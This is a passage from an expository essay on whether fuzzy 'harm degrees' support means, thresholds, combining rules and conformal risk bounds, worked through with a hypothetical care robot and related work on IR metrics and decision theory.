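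Their advice is to analyse the data freely and check afterwards whether the conclusion requires a scale that the data could plausibly have. That seems right for research, where a surprising pattern leads to further inquiry. It also makes the check easier, because a single conclusion may need much less than a full interval scale. The comparison of A and B, for example, needs only one gap. But the advice works only if someone does the check, and a person who reads that B has the lower mean harm degree usually can't do it unless the designers also publish how they obtained the degrees.

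### Numbers and harm

"Robot A's mean on the first list is 0.18" is a true statement, and no theory of measurement rules it out. Ferrante and colleagues quote Adams, Fagot and Robinson, who wrote in 1965 that statistical operations are appropriate or inappropriate only relative to the statements people make with them. The statement "Robot A is more harmful on average" needs more support than the arithmetic.

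The support this comparison needs depends on what the degrees represent. If a degree is the share of speakers who would call an outcome harmful, the sum of the degrees is the average number of outcomes a speaker would call harmful. That number is 0.36 for A's two outcomes and 0.32 for B's. The comparison is then meaningful and true, but it is about how often people would apply a word, not how much anyone suffers.

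The difference can be large. Suppose one robot kills a person once in a hundred attempts and another causes three bruises in a hundred, with no contact in the other attempts. On the first list, with death at degree 1, the means are 0.01 and 0.0108, so the robot that kills has the lower mean. Even an absolute scale doesn't help, because the comparison is correct for degrees, but anyone who reads it as a comparison of amounts of harm will choose the wrong robot.

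### Averages in the evaluation of search engines

The dispute over averages became practical in search engine research. One common score, the reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, or 0 if there is none. Researchers average such scores over many queries. Ferrante and colleagues argue that most of the popular scores are not on an interval scale, and propose replacing each possible value with its place in the order of values, so that the steps between values are equal.

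With lists of four results, the possible reciprocal ranks are 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, and the evenly spaced versions are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose engine X ranks its first relevant result 1st for one query and 4th for another, while engine Y ranks it 2nd for both.

| | Engine X | Engine Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.625 | 0.5 | X |
| Mean evenly spaced score | 0.625 | 0.75 | Y |

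Such changes also occur in real evaluations. Ferrante and colleagues recalculated results from standard test collections, which changed about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly. Some differences became significant and others stopped being significant. This is good evidence that the distinction between ordinal and interval data can matter in practice, although some statisticians had argued from simulations that it rarely does. It doesn't show which version of the scores is right.

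Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replied that the existing scores are well founded and more meaningful than the evenly spaced ones. As *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) quotes the argument, the gaps between values on an interval scale must match the differences in whatever the score measures, here the usefulness of the results, but the values need not be evenly spaced. An objection to a score must therefore rest on what users find useful, not on uneven spacing alone. *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (2023), which sides with the evenly spaced approach, describes the opposing view as the claim that a score can count as an interval scale if it has a real-world basis of this kind.

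Moffat is right about the definition of an interval scale. The first care robot team's degrees are unevenly spaced, but they would be on an interval scale if people judged the gaps to have those sizes. Replacing them with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would make the spacing even without making it correct. But by the same definition, anyone who keeps the original reciprocal rank scores needs some evidence that moving the first relevant result from position 2 to position 1 helps a user as much as having one in position 2 instead of none, since reciprocal rank counts each as a gain of 0.5.

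Ferrante and colleagues also describe an earlier and more neutral suggestion by Stephen Robertson. Blind feedback, a technique that expands a query with words from the top results, appeared helpful when researchers took the arithmetic mean of a score and harmful when they took its geometric mean, which amounts to averaging the score's logarithm. Robertson argued that if there is no reason to think either the score or its logarithm has equal intervals, both are equally valid and measure different things. A conclusion that holds under many transformations is robust. The care robot's designers could apply the same test by trying several lists acceptable to people and reporting a comparison of means only if it comes out the same on all of them.

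### Weighting decisions by membership

Economists have recently begun to use membership degrees as weights in decisions. Classical decision theory starts from a fixed set of possible states of the world, and each state is either in the set or not. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, find this too rigid and let a state belong to the set to any degree from 0 to 1. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1.

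Their general theory requires only an ordinal scale, with 0 reserved for complete impossibility. It sets three conditions for a decision rule. The rule should respect weak dominance, so it shouldn't rank an action below one that is never better and sometimes worse. States with degree 0 should make no difference. And if the rule already picks an action that would be best in some state, raising that state's degree shouldn't make the rule switch to an action that wouldn't be best in that state. None of these conditions depends on how far apart two degrees are.

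The specific rules multiply by the degrees, so the degrees must be on a ratio scale. One rule adds up the welfare an action would produce in each state, weighted by the state's degree, and picks the action with the highest total. Another uses regret, which is how much worse an action does in a state than the best available action. It multiplies each regret by the state's degree and picks the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

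Dominitz and Manski illustrate the rules with a doctor who must choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively. Adding numbers to their example shows how much depends on the scale. Suppose treatment gives a welfare of 0.7 whether or not the patient is ill, while watching gives 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if ill. The doctor thinks the chance of illness might be 10%, with degree 0.64, or 60%, with degree 0.36. Watching has an expected welfare of 0.9 if the chance is 10% and 0.4 if it is 60%, so treating has a regret of 0.2 in the first case and watching has a regret of 0.3 in the second.

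| Degrees of the two states | Weighted welfare (watch, treat) | Largest weighted regret (watch, treat) | Both rules choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 and 0.36 | 0.72, 0.70 | 0.108, 0.128 | watch |
| Halved: 0.32 and 0.18 | 0.36, 0.35 | 0.054, 0.064 | watch |
| Raised by 0.3: 0.94 and 0.66 | 1.11, 1.12 | 0.198, 0.188 | treat |
| Square roots: 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.18, 0.16 | treat |

Halving all the degrees changes neither choice, which is why Dominitz and Manski can say that an upper limit of 1 only simplifies the notation. Adding a constant to all the degrees reverses both choices, so an interval scale isn't enough to determine them.

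They also tried weighting welfare by degree in the worst-case rule, which picks the action with the highest minimum welfare, and found that the weighted rule often breaks their conditions. If welfare is always positive, an impossible state, which has degree 0, gets a weighted welfare of 0, lower than that of any state with a positive degree. The impossible state is then the worst case for every action, so the rule can't choose between them.

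Dominitz and Manski plan to collect degrees from real decision makers but have not yet done so, and they regard it as an open question whether people will find the concept useful. In the patient's case, they would have to ask about a ratio, because both rules recommend watching exactly when the first state's degree is more than 1.5 times the second's. A doctor can probably say that a 10% chance of illness is more fully possible than a 60% chance, but few doctors will ever have considered whether it is more than 1.5 times as fully possible.

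## What a proved threshold says

The claim "harm degree stays below 0.2" only compares each outcome's degree with one fixed number, so it needs only a ranking, whereas means, sums and most connectives need more. A graded safety theorem therefore requires less of the scale than most other uses of membership degrees, as long as the designers fix the threshold in the right way.

### From a threshold to a set

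An outcome is reachable if some sequence of moves in the model leads to it. Let R be the set of reachable outcomes and C the cut at 0.2, which is the set of all outcomes with a harm degree below 0.2. "Every reachable outcome has harm degree below 0.2" means that every member of R is a member of C, so the theorem holds exactly when R lies inside C. (Most papers define a cut by "at least" instead of "below". Their cut at 0.2 contains the outcomes that C leaves out.)

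C has a sharp boundary even though "harmful" doesn't. On the first care robot team's list, C contains "no contact", "startle" and "bump", so the theorem means that the robot never causes a bruise or a fracture. The proof doesn't have to mention degrees. The designers could use the membership function once, to list the forbidden outcomes, and then run an ordinary model checker, a program that searches everything a modelled system can do for a path to a forbidden outcome.

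Li, Droste and Lei (2012), in *Model Checking of Linear-Time Properties in Multi-Valued Systems*, prove a more general result for systems whose moves also have degrees. In their logic, "always" takes the lowest degree along a run. They show that a graded requirement holds exactly when an ordinary requirement holds at each level, so existing model checkers can check it. With five degrees ordered from lowest to highest, four ordinary checks are enough, because every outcome meets the bottom level automatically. The algorithm starts from the top level, and if a check fails, it returns that level and a run that breaks the requirement.

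With graded moves, the choice of scale matters again. For Li and colleagues, a system meets a requirement if every run satisfies the requirement at least to the degree that the run is possible. Suppose a bruise is possible to degree 0.5. It doesn't violate "always not harmful" on the first list, where it is "not harmful" to degree 0.64, but it does violate it on the second, where that degree is 0.4. The test compares how possible an outcome is with how harmless it is, and a ranking of harms doesn't support that comparison. The care robot's designers can avoid this problem by using an ordinary model, in which each move is either possible or impossible.

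Thresholds also reduce to ordinary requirements in richer languages. *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments* (2016) uses a temporal logic in which designers can combine degrees with any functions. In one example, a requirement has value 1 if every request gets a grant in the next cycle and the grant lasts two cycles. The value drops to 2/3 if the grant covers only the first of those cycles and to 1/3 if only the second. For any set of values, there is an ordinary automaton that accepts exactly the runs whose value is in that set. An automaton is an abstract machine that reads a run step by step. In the example, "at least 0.5" and "at least 0.6" pick out the same runs, because the requirement never has a value between 1/3 and 2/3.

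*Discounting in LTL* (2014) gives a similar translation for requirements whose value falls the longer an event takes to occur. These requirements can take infinitely many values, but a single threshold leaves only finitely many cases to distinguish. For example, if the value starts at 1 and halves with each step of delay, "above 0.2" means a delay of at most two steps.

### The same set under other numbers

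Let φ be a strictly increasing function that rescales the degrees, and let t be the threshold. Because φ preserves order, μ(x) is below t exactly when φ(μ(x)) is below φ(t), so the cut at t before rescaling and the cut at φ(t) after it are the same set. *On the uniqueness of L-fuzzy sets in the representation of families* (He and Wang, 2016) restates an earlier theorem that extends this result to degrees from many other ordered structures.

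| Threshold | Outcomes below it |
|---|---|
| 0.2 on the first list | no contact, startle, bump |
| √0.2, about 0.447, on the second list | no contact, startle, bump |
| 0.2 on the second list | no contact |

On the second list, "at most 0.2" would let in a startle, whose degree is exactly 0.2, but would still exclude a bump.

So the theorem still holds when the numbers change, as long as the threshold changes in the same way. If the threshold stays at 0.2, the theorem may be false, so the statement "harm degree stays below 0.2" is not meaningful on its own on an ordinal scale.

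Without their numbers, the cuts contain only the ranking. A formula by He and Wang gives the number of membership functions that share one family of cuts. If degrees come in tenths and a fracture has degree 1, the formula gives 210 functions for the care robot's five outcomes, one for each way of choosing four lower values. If the outcome "no contact" must have degree 0, 84 remain. The cuts determine the function only when the scale has exactly five values.

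*Fuzzy set representation of a prior distribution* (2008) notes that the cuts at every threshold, taken together, fully determine a fuzzy set. *Relations of endograph metric and Γ-convergence on fuzzy sets* (2022) includes the converse, that a family of sets labelled with numbers and nested in the right way comes from exactly one fuzzy set. All the information in a membership function beyond its ranking is therefore in the pairing of numbers with cuts. A reader who has the number 0.2 but not the function doesn't know which cut it labels.

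A reader needs the membership function even when degrees are on an absolute scale. If a degree is the share of speakers who call an outcome harmful, the reader still has to know that the designers counted speakers, and which outcomes fewer than one in five called harmful.

Thresholds at 0 and 1 are an exception. The bound "harm degree stays below 1" is meaningful even if people can only rank the outcomes between the two ends, because rescalings that keep 0 and 1 fixed also preserve the cut at 1. It means that the robot never causes anything in the core of "harmful", the set of outcomes with degree 1. This is useful only if 1 marks the clear cases of harm and not just the worst outcome on the list.

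### Reference cases

The designers can avoid the bare number by proving that every outcome is "milder than a bruise", where "milder" means that "harmful" applies less fully. In symbols, μ(x) < μ(bruise) for every reachable x. Any increasing rescaling preserves this order, so the statement needs only an ordinal scale. Mineralogists make a similar comparison when they describe a stone as softer than quartz.

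The theorem doesn't even require a full ranking. People only have to agree on which outcomes are milder than the bruise. They could disagree about whether a startle is more harmful than a bump, and the theorem would still mean the same thing to all of them.

The choice of reference case matters if the list of outcomes might grow. On the first list, every threshold above 0.16 and up to 0.36 gives the same cut, so "below 0.2", "milder than a bruise" and "no more harmful than a bump" are the same theorem while there are only five outcomes. If the designers add a graze, with degree 0.25, "milder than a bruise" permits it and the other two versions forbid it. Designers who expect to extend the list should decide which comparison they mean before they publish the theorem.

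"A bruise" is also vague, since it can mean anything from a faint mark to a badly swollen hip. A reference case should be one particular bruise, such as a blue mark two centimetres across on the forearm that fades within a week. Readers can then picture it and decide whether they would accept it, which they can't do with 0.2. They still need to compare other outcomes with it, which may be impossible for some breaches of privacy.

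Either way, the designers have drawn a sharp line, which fuzzy logic was supposed to make unnecessary. In *Vagueness and linguistics*, van Rooij (2011) argues that the logic itself has a similar problem, because even with infinitely many truth values there is a sharp boundary between the things that have a property to degree 1 and the things that don't. A fuzzy logician might answer that nobody is tall to degree 1, but van Rooij cites Timothy Williamson's reply that there would still be a sharp boundary at 0.5.

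The complaint is fair, and it applies even more to a threshold, because nothing in the ordinary use of "harmful" puts a boundary between two nearly identical grazes. But a specification has to forbid some outcomes and allow others, so the designers have to draw a line somewhere. Using a membership function let them postpone that choice until they set the threshold, and a reference case at least makes the choice easy for others to see and dispute.

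### Threshold safety

Researchers who verify software call a requirement on runs a safety property if every run that breaks it does so within finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. This sense of "safety" has nothing to do with injury. "The robot never bruises anyone" is a safety property because the first bruise violates it permanently. "The robot eventually finishes the lift" is not, because the robot might still finish no matter how long it has taken.

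In *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023), Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç extended this idea to properties that give each run a value instead of a yes-or-no verdict. They imagine a "ghost monitor" that watches a run and tracks every value the run could still have in the end. A property is safe if the monitor can reject every false claim of the form "this run's value is at least v" after finitely many steps.

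In *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) call a quantitative property threshold safe if, for every v, the runs with a value of at least v form an ordinary safety property. They prove that when the values are totally ordered, a quantitative property is safe exactly when it is threshold safe. With incomparable values, a property can be threshold safe without being safe. For totally ordered values, a reader can therefore understand graded safety as ordinary safety at every threshold.

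The definition assumes that higher values are better, but higher harm degrees are worse. Let the value of a run be its highest harm degree. On a run that has gone well so far, the claim "this run's value is at least 0.36" may be false, but the monitor can never reject it, because a bruise might still happen. The highest harm degree is therefore not a safe property under this definition, even though a bound on it is what a safety engineer wants.

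The solution is to reverse the order and ask whether the monitor can reject every false claim of the form "at most v". Boker and colleagues call a property co-safe if a monitor can do this. Their example is the longest time that a system takes to grant a request, where the claim "at most 5 ticks" fails permanently as soon as one request has waited more than 5 ticks. The table shows the care robot over four attempts on the first list.

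| Attempt | Outcome | Lowest value the run can still have | "At most 0.2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No contact | 0 | still possible |
| 2 | Bump | 0.16 | still possible |
| 3 | Startle | 0.16 | still possible |
| 4 | Bruise | 0.36 | rejected |

The third column never falls, so nothing the robot does later can repair the violation. A long-run average is different because later attempts can always change it. The theorem about thresholds also holds in reverse, so the highest harm degree is co-safe exactly when "at most v" is an ordinary safety property for every v.

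"At most" and "below" can differ if there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose a robot presses slightly harder on each attempt, and the degree of harm halves its distance to 0.2 each time: 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on. Every outcome is below 0.2, but the smallest number that none of them exceeds is 0.2. If that number is the value of the run, "the run's value is below 0.2" is false, but you can't tell this from any finite part of the run. A bound on each outcome avoids this problem, because a single outcome at or above 0.2 would refute it.

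These definitions rely only on the order of the values, so the highest harm degree is co-safe on both teams' lists. Henzinger and colleagues also define an approximate version of safety, in which the monitor may miss violations smaller than a fixed error. That version adds the error to a degree, so it needs a scale on which differences between degrees are meaningful. An error of 0.15 is larger than the gap between a startle and a bump on the first list (0.12) but smaller than that gap on the second (0.2).

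### Bounds at many thresholds

The best argument for graded theorems is that people draw the line for "harmful" in different places. A theorem about one sharp definition helps only the people who accept that definition. Bounds at several thresholds can help others too, because the cut at a higher threshold always lies inside the cut at a lower one.

van Deemter, in *Vagueness Facilitates Search*, makes a related argument about why vague words are useful. A diamond thief is one of 1,000 palace eunuchs, and a dying witness says only that the thief is tall. If the Emperor counts the tallest 500 as tall and searches them in any order, he can expect to search about 250. But the witness may have had a looser standard, and the thief may be among the other 500. The Emperor then searches about 750 people, which is worse than the 500 he could have expected with no description at all. If he lines everyone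 up by height and starts with the tallest, he doesn't need to know where the witness drew the line. He only needs taller people to be more likely to be called tall. van Deemter thinks this favours theories with degrees, but adds that an ordinal scale might do just as well.

Readers of a safety theorem can use a ranking in the same way. If the designers prove that nothing the robot does is more harmful than a bump, anyone who thinks harm starts at a bruise, or at something worse, can conclude that the robot never does anything they consider harmful. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for someone who counts bumps as harmful.

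For a single model, the strictest bound implies all the looser ones, so listing the looser ones would be redundant. A list of bounds is informative when stricter bounds need stronger assumptions. The care robot's designers might prove the following.

| Every outcome is milder than | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|
| a fracture | none |
| a bruise | doesn't pull away during the lift |
| a bump | keeps still, with both hands on the rail |

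A relative who would tolerate a bump but not a bruise can use the middle row to judge whether the person is likely to pull away. A single yes-or-no definition of "harmful" would have given only one of these rows, which might not be the one the relative needs.

The designers could have written this table without degrees, since it needs only the ranking. A membership function is more useful when outcomes vary continuously. Suppose, as before, that the degree rises in a straight line from 0 at 10 newtons of contact force to 1 at 60 newtons, and that the designers prove that an arm moving at s centimetres per second never presses harder than 2s newtons. For speeds from 5 to 30, the harm degree is then at most (2s − 10)/50, which is 0.2 at a speed of 10 and 0.6 at a speed of 20, so a single proof covers every threshold. But the bound in newtons is easier to understand here, and it doesn't depend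 on the choice of a straight line. Degrees are mainly useful when force, noise and sudden movement can all cause harm and the designers want one ranking that covers all three.

Nested bounds also help only people who share the ranking. In van Deemter's story, "tall" depends on height alone, so any two people's sets of tall men are nested. If one person counts a bump as harmful but not a startle, and another does the reverse, neither person's set of harms contains the other's. Moving the cutoff on a single ranking can't produce both sets, so the two people would need separate theorems.

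### Degree of "harmful" and amount of harm

Severity, like height, has no obvious upper limit, but a harm degree stops at 1 once an outcome is clearly harmful, just as the degree to which someone is tall stops at 1 once they are clearly tall. A fracture and a death both have degree 1, so every cut contains both of them or neither. If two robots are alike except that one can break a finger and the other can kill, the same theorems of the form "harm degree stays below t" hold for both. This is not a disadvantage for a robot that meets a limit of 0.2, because that limit rules out both fractures and deaths.

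It becomes a serious disadvantage when a robot can't avoid every clear harm. Lifting a very frail person may always carry some risk of a fracture, and the designers would then want to prove that nothing worse can happen, which harm degrees can't express. Using a fracture as a reference case doesn't help if "worse" means that "harmful" applies more fully, because "harmful" already applies fully to a fracture. "Nothing worse than a fracture" would then be true of every robot, including one that kills people.

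Below degree 1, ranking events by how clearly they count as harm can also disagree with ranking them by severity. If a fright that keeps someone in bed for a month is a less clear case of harm than a bruise, then "always milder than a bruise" permits the fright, although most readers would take the phrase to rule out anything so severe.

The designers can deal with both problems by ranking severity separately and giving it its own limit. The table assumes they judge a month in bed more severe than a fracture.

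| Outcome | "Harmful" applies less fully than to a bruise | No more severe than a fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Bump | yes | yes |
| A month in bed from fright | yes | no |
| Bruise | no | yes |
| Fracture | no | yes |
| Death | no | no |

A robot that meets both limits can cause only the outcomes marked "yes" in both columns, which here means only the bump. For the very frail person, the designers could keep only the severity limit, which allows a fracture but not a death. They can combine the limits without a common scale, or deciding how much severity is equivalent to a given degree of "harmful", because each limit defines an ordinary set and the permitted outcomes are those in both sets.

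## Bounds over long runs, several components and chance

A limit on the harm degree applies to one outcome at a time. But a care robot may help someone out of bed every morning for years, it has several parts that could hurt them, and it may slip or misjudge a movement at random. To state one bound for a whole run, a whole machine or an uncertain outcome, designers have to combine many degrees into a single number, and for that the degrees usually have to do more than rank outcomes by harm.

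### "Always" as a long conjunction

"The robot is always harmless" means that it is harmless at step 1, and at step 2, and so on to the last step. Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Reason*, use this reading to calculate the degree of "always" for runs that end. They start at the last step and work backwards, using the chosen rule for "and" to combine the degree at each step with the result for all later steps. The last step has no later steps, so they combine its degree with 1, which leaves it unchanged.

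Suppose the robot's sleeve brushes the person at every step, with a harm degree of 0.01 each time. If "not" is computed as 1 − x, each step is "not harmful" to degree 0.99. The table gives the degree to which "always not harmful" holds.

| Steps | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0 |

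After 100 identical brushes, the robot is almost perfectly harmless under the minimum and not harmless at all under the Łukasiewicz rule.

A theorem that "always not harmful" has degree at least 0.8 therefore guarantees different things under different rules for combining steps. Under the minimum, no single step has a harm degree above 0.2, however long the run. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, the harm degrees of all the steps add up to at most 0.2. Over 100 equal steps, that allows 0.002 each, and the product rule allows about 0.0022 each. For the care robot, the theorem permits the following outcomes in one run.

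| Rule for "and" | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | any number of startles and bumps | any number of startles |
| Product or Łukasiewicz | five startles, or one bump and one startle | one startle |

The product and the Łukasiewicz rule nearly agree here because multiplying numbers slightly below 1 is almost the same as adding up their shortfalls. They differ more when the bound is lower. For example, a bound of 0.3 permits 119 brushes of the sleeve under the product and 70 under the Łukasiewicz rule. At 0.8, the choice between these two rules matters much less than whether to limit the worst step or the total.

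Someone who thinks that one bump barely counts as harm may still think that a bump every morning for a year clearly does. That is a reason to limit the total, but the designers then have to define a step. Suppose a brush lasts ten seconds, and each log entry during it is "not harmful" to degree 0.99. If the robot logs one entry per second, the product gives "always not harmful" a degree of 0.90. With ten entries per second, it gives 0.37. The minimum gives 0.99 at both rates. A limit on the total also has to name a period, because any harm that keeps recurring to the same degree will eventually exceed it.

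### The choice of rule in current systems

Andreoni and colleagues write that the evaluation of the connectives is "not fixed univocally", and they develop all three versions. They also show that two wordings of one requirement can have different degrees. Suppose the robot's arm should stay slow until the person is seated, and stay slow throughout if they never sit down. The first wording is checked step by step, and requires that either the person is seated now, or the arm is slow now and the requirement holds from the next step on. The second wording is "slow until the person is seated, or always slow". The two are equivalent in ordinary temporal logic. Now take a run of two steps in which "slow" has degrees 0.5 and 0.4, and "seated" has degrees 0.6 and 0.7.

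| Rule | Step by step | "Until, or always" |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.764 | 0.792 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 0.8 |

With the Łukasiewicz rule, this run meets a required degree of 0.9 under one wording of the formula but not under the other. So designers who use any rules except the minimum and maximum can't let an engineer simplify the wording of a formula after they have chosen the threshold.

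Engineers often choose a rule for combining degrees because a neural network learns well with it. *Time to Reason* trained a network on sequences of images. Each sequence was labelled only with whether it obeyed a temporal rule, so the network had to learn what the individual images showed. With two kinds of image, it did well under all three combining rules. With eight, it recognised 89.2% of images under the product, 37.6% under the Łukasiewicz rule and 19.9% under the minimum. Training adjusts the network wherever a small change would improve the result, and under the minimum only one step in each sequence affects the result. This is a good reason to train with the product, but it is irrelevant to what a degree of 0.8 means.

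Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, use two rules, the product and the minimum, in a system that learns to recognise objects in simple grid games and then plans moves. The product worked for learning, while the minimum failed with every amount of training data they tried. For planning, the minimum did better once they added random noise to help the search. On sliding puzzles where the plan could be no longer than the shortest solution, the minimum solved every puzzle and the product solved 90.4%. They could switch rules without rewriting any formula, which is convenient for engineers but means that a reader of a theorem can't determine the degree from the written formula alone.

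### What a finite record can refute

A bound is proved for a model of the robot, so if the model is wrong, a log from the real robot may contradict the bound. Whether a log can do this depends on how the bound summarises the run. A single bruise refutes "the highest harm degree is at most 0.2". For a long-run average, Boker and colleagues show, using response times as their example, that no finite record can refute a claim of the form "at most v" or "at least v". A discounted value gives later steps less and less weight, so after enough steps the rest of the run can hardly change it, and a finite record can refute any false claim of either form.

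This example uses the same log of four attempts as before (no contact, a bump, a startle and a bruise). The discounted value in the table is calculated using degrees from the first list, with a weight of 1/2 for the first attempt, 1/4 for the second, and so on.

| Summary of the whole run | Range still possible after four attempts | "At most 0.2" |
|---|---|---|
| Highest harm degree | 0.36 to 1 | refuted |
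| Discounted harm degree | 0.07 to 0.13 | confirmed |
| Long-run average | 0 to 1 | undecided |

The discounted bound is the only one that can be confirmed from the log, but only because it gives distant attempts almost no weight. After three harmless attempts, the remaining weights add up to 1/8, so a robot that broke a bone on every attempt from the fourth onwards would still satisfy the bound. If the weights fall by 1% per attempt instead of 50%, the same is true of a robot that starts breaking bones after 161 harmless attempts. Discounting makes sense for money, which people would rather have sooner, but it is hard to see why a fracture next year should matter less to the person who suffers it.

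The long-run average has the opposite fault. A robot that bruises someone every day for ten years and then stops has a long-run average of 0. The designers can fix this by bounding the mean over every 100 consecutive attempts. One logged stretch of 100 attempts with a total above 20 is then enough to refute the bound.

### Several components

Suppose separate teams prove that the robot's lifting arm, its loudspeaker and its wheeled base each have a harm degree below 0.2. The rule for "or" then determines the degree of "some part does harm". The last column of the table gives the limit each part would have to meet to keep the whole robot's degree below 0.2.

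| Rule for "or" | Bound for three parts | Bound for ten parts | Limit needed per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| a + b − ab | 0.488 | 0.89 | 0.072 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.6 | 1 | 0.067 |

In *Time to Reason*, Andreoni and colleagues describe the assumption behind each rule. The maximum keeps only the strongest evidence, a + b − ab treats the parts like independent events, and the Łukasiewicz rule treats truth as a quantity that adds up until it reaches 1.

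These assumptions are easiest to test if a degree is a share of speakers. Suppose 100 people judge a lift in which all three parts did something, and 20 of them call each part's effect harmful. If the same 20 people object every time, the share who think that some part did harm is 0.2. If a separate group of 20 objects to each part, it is 0.6. If objections to the three parts are independent, it is about 0.49. The designers can find out which is closest by asking the same people about all three parts. Until they do, they can safely assume only that the share is at most 0.6.

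If people rank the effects in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line, the maximum is exact, because anyone who objects to a milder effect also objects to a worse one. A shared ranking is plausible for bumps and bruises, but less so for an arm and a loudspeaker, since the people who mind noise may not be the ones who mind being gripped.

If a degree instead records how fully "harmful" applies, the evidence has to come from judgements about combined cases. On the first list, a bump has degree 0.16 and a startle 0.04. If people judge a lift with both to be no more clearly harmful than a lift with the bump alone, their judgements support the maximum. Their judgements would support the Łukasiewicz rule only if they matched the combination with a single outcome of degree 0.20.

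Parts can also do harm together that none of them does alone, and then even the Łukasiewicz bound is too low, because it covers only the sentence "some part does harm". On the earlier scale, the degree rises in a straight line from 0 at 10 newtons of contact force to 1 at 60 newtons, so a part that presses with 20 newtons has degree 0.2. If three such parts press on the same spot at once, the force is 60 newtons and the degree is 1. The designers need to prove a bound on the total force, or prove that the parts never press on the same spot at the same time.

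### Expected harm and the chance of a bruise

When the model includes chance, the designers can bound the expected harm degree, which is the average of the outcomes' degrees weighted by their probabilities. For example, they might prove that it is at most 0.2. They can also prove that a bruise or worse has probability at most p, which requires knowing which outcomes are at least as harmful as a bruise but doesn't use their degrees.

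Suppose the real probabilities match robot A's earlier record, with a bruise on half of its attempts and no contact on the rest. Its expected harm degree is then 0.18 on the first list, which is within the limit of 0.2, and 0.3 on the second, which is over it. Both teams agree that the probability of a bruise or worse is 1/2. On an ordinal scale, therefore, only the statement about probability is meaningful.

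A robot with an expected harm degree of 0.18 can bruise someone on every other attempt, which would surprise most people. On the first list, the limit of 0.2 also allows a robot that always bumps the person (0.16) and one that breaks a bone on every fifth attempt (0.2).

Still, a bound on the mean has a consequence that doesn't depend on what the degrees represent. Let q be the probability of a bruise or worse. Every such outcome has a degree of at least 0.36 on the first list and no outcome has a negative degree, so the mean is at least 0.36q. If the mean is at most 0.2, then q is at most 0.2/0.36, or 5/9. This is an application of Markov's inequality. It would hold even if the degrees were arbitrary labels, because the calculation uses them only as numbers and the conclusion is only about the probability of a bruise or worse.

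The limit of 5/9 is a weak guarantee, but it can't be improved, since a robot that bruises on five attempts in nine and otherwise makes no contact has a mean of exactly 0.2. To guarantee by this method that a bruise or worse happens at most once in a thousand attempts, the designers would have to prove a mean of at most 0.00036. A simpler method would be to give every outcome milder than a bruise the number 0 and every other outcome the number 1, so that the mean is the probability of a bruise or worse.

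The risk of harm over time depends on the number of attempts as well as the probability per attempt. A robot that makes four lifts a day makes 1,460 a year. If the chance of a bruise is one in a thousand on each lift and the lifts are independent, the chance of at least one bruise in the year is 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁶⁰, or about 77%. The product rule applies here because these are probabilities of independent events. The expected number of bruises is 1.46 whether or not the lifts are independent.

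### Conformal risk control

Designers often don't know the probabilities, so they can't prove a bound on the mean from a model. Conformal risk control derives such a bound from test data. It requires a loss between 0 and some maximum B, and a setting that makes the system more or less cautious. For the care robot, the loss could be the harm degree, with B = 1, and the setting could be a speed limit.

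*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives the rule for choosing the setting. With n test cases and a target α, the designers use the least cautious setting at which

(total loss on the test cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose they have 99 test lifts and a target of 0.2, and a simulator gives the outcome of each lift at several speeds.

| Speed limit (cm/s) | Total harm degree | Average | Total plus 1, divided by 100 |
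|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27.5 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| 20 | 19.5 | 0.197 | 0.205 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 0.143 | 0.152 |

They choose 15. At 20, the plain average is below 0.2, but it leaves no room for a bad hundredth lift.

To see why this works, suppose the designers already knew the outcome of the next lift and chose the fastest speed at which all 100 lifts average at most 0.2. The real rule uses the worst possible outcome for the next lift, so it never gives a faster speed than that. If going slower never increases harm, the next lift does no more harm at the real speed than at the imagined one. If each of the 100 lifts was equally likely to come last, the expected harm of the last one at the imagined speed is the average, which is at most 0.2. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into similar steps, one about stability and one about risk.

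Both conditions can fail. A very slow lift may leave a frail person hanging in a sling, which could hurt more than a quick lift. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that when more caution can increase the loss, the expected loss may come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. Replacing each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one restores the guarantee, but the chosen setting may then be much more cautious than necessary. The other condition fails if the test lifts involve different people from those the robot later helps.

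The result also depends on the list of degrees, and the designers cannot determine from the statistics whether to enter 0.36 or 0.6 for a bruise.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) applies the idea to language models that extract names from text, answer questions, classify inputs or fill in structured records. The system scores each answer for reliability and withholds those below a threshold. The aim is to keep the mean error of the released answers at or below a target, with 90% confidence in the calibration. Kotte's basic test adds a margin to the observed mean error. The margin is about 0.04 with 1,000 released answers in the calibration data and about 0.12 with 100. With 100 answers, a target of 0.2 would therefore require an observed error below 0.08.

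For question answering, each error is 0 or 1, so the mean is the frequency of errors. For names, the error is 1 minus the F1 score, which combines the share of reported names that are right with the share of true names that the model found. Averaging this error assumes that equal differences in the score are equally important.

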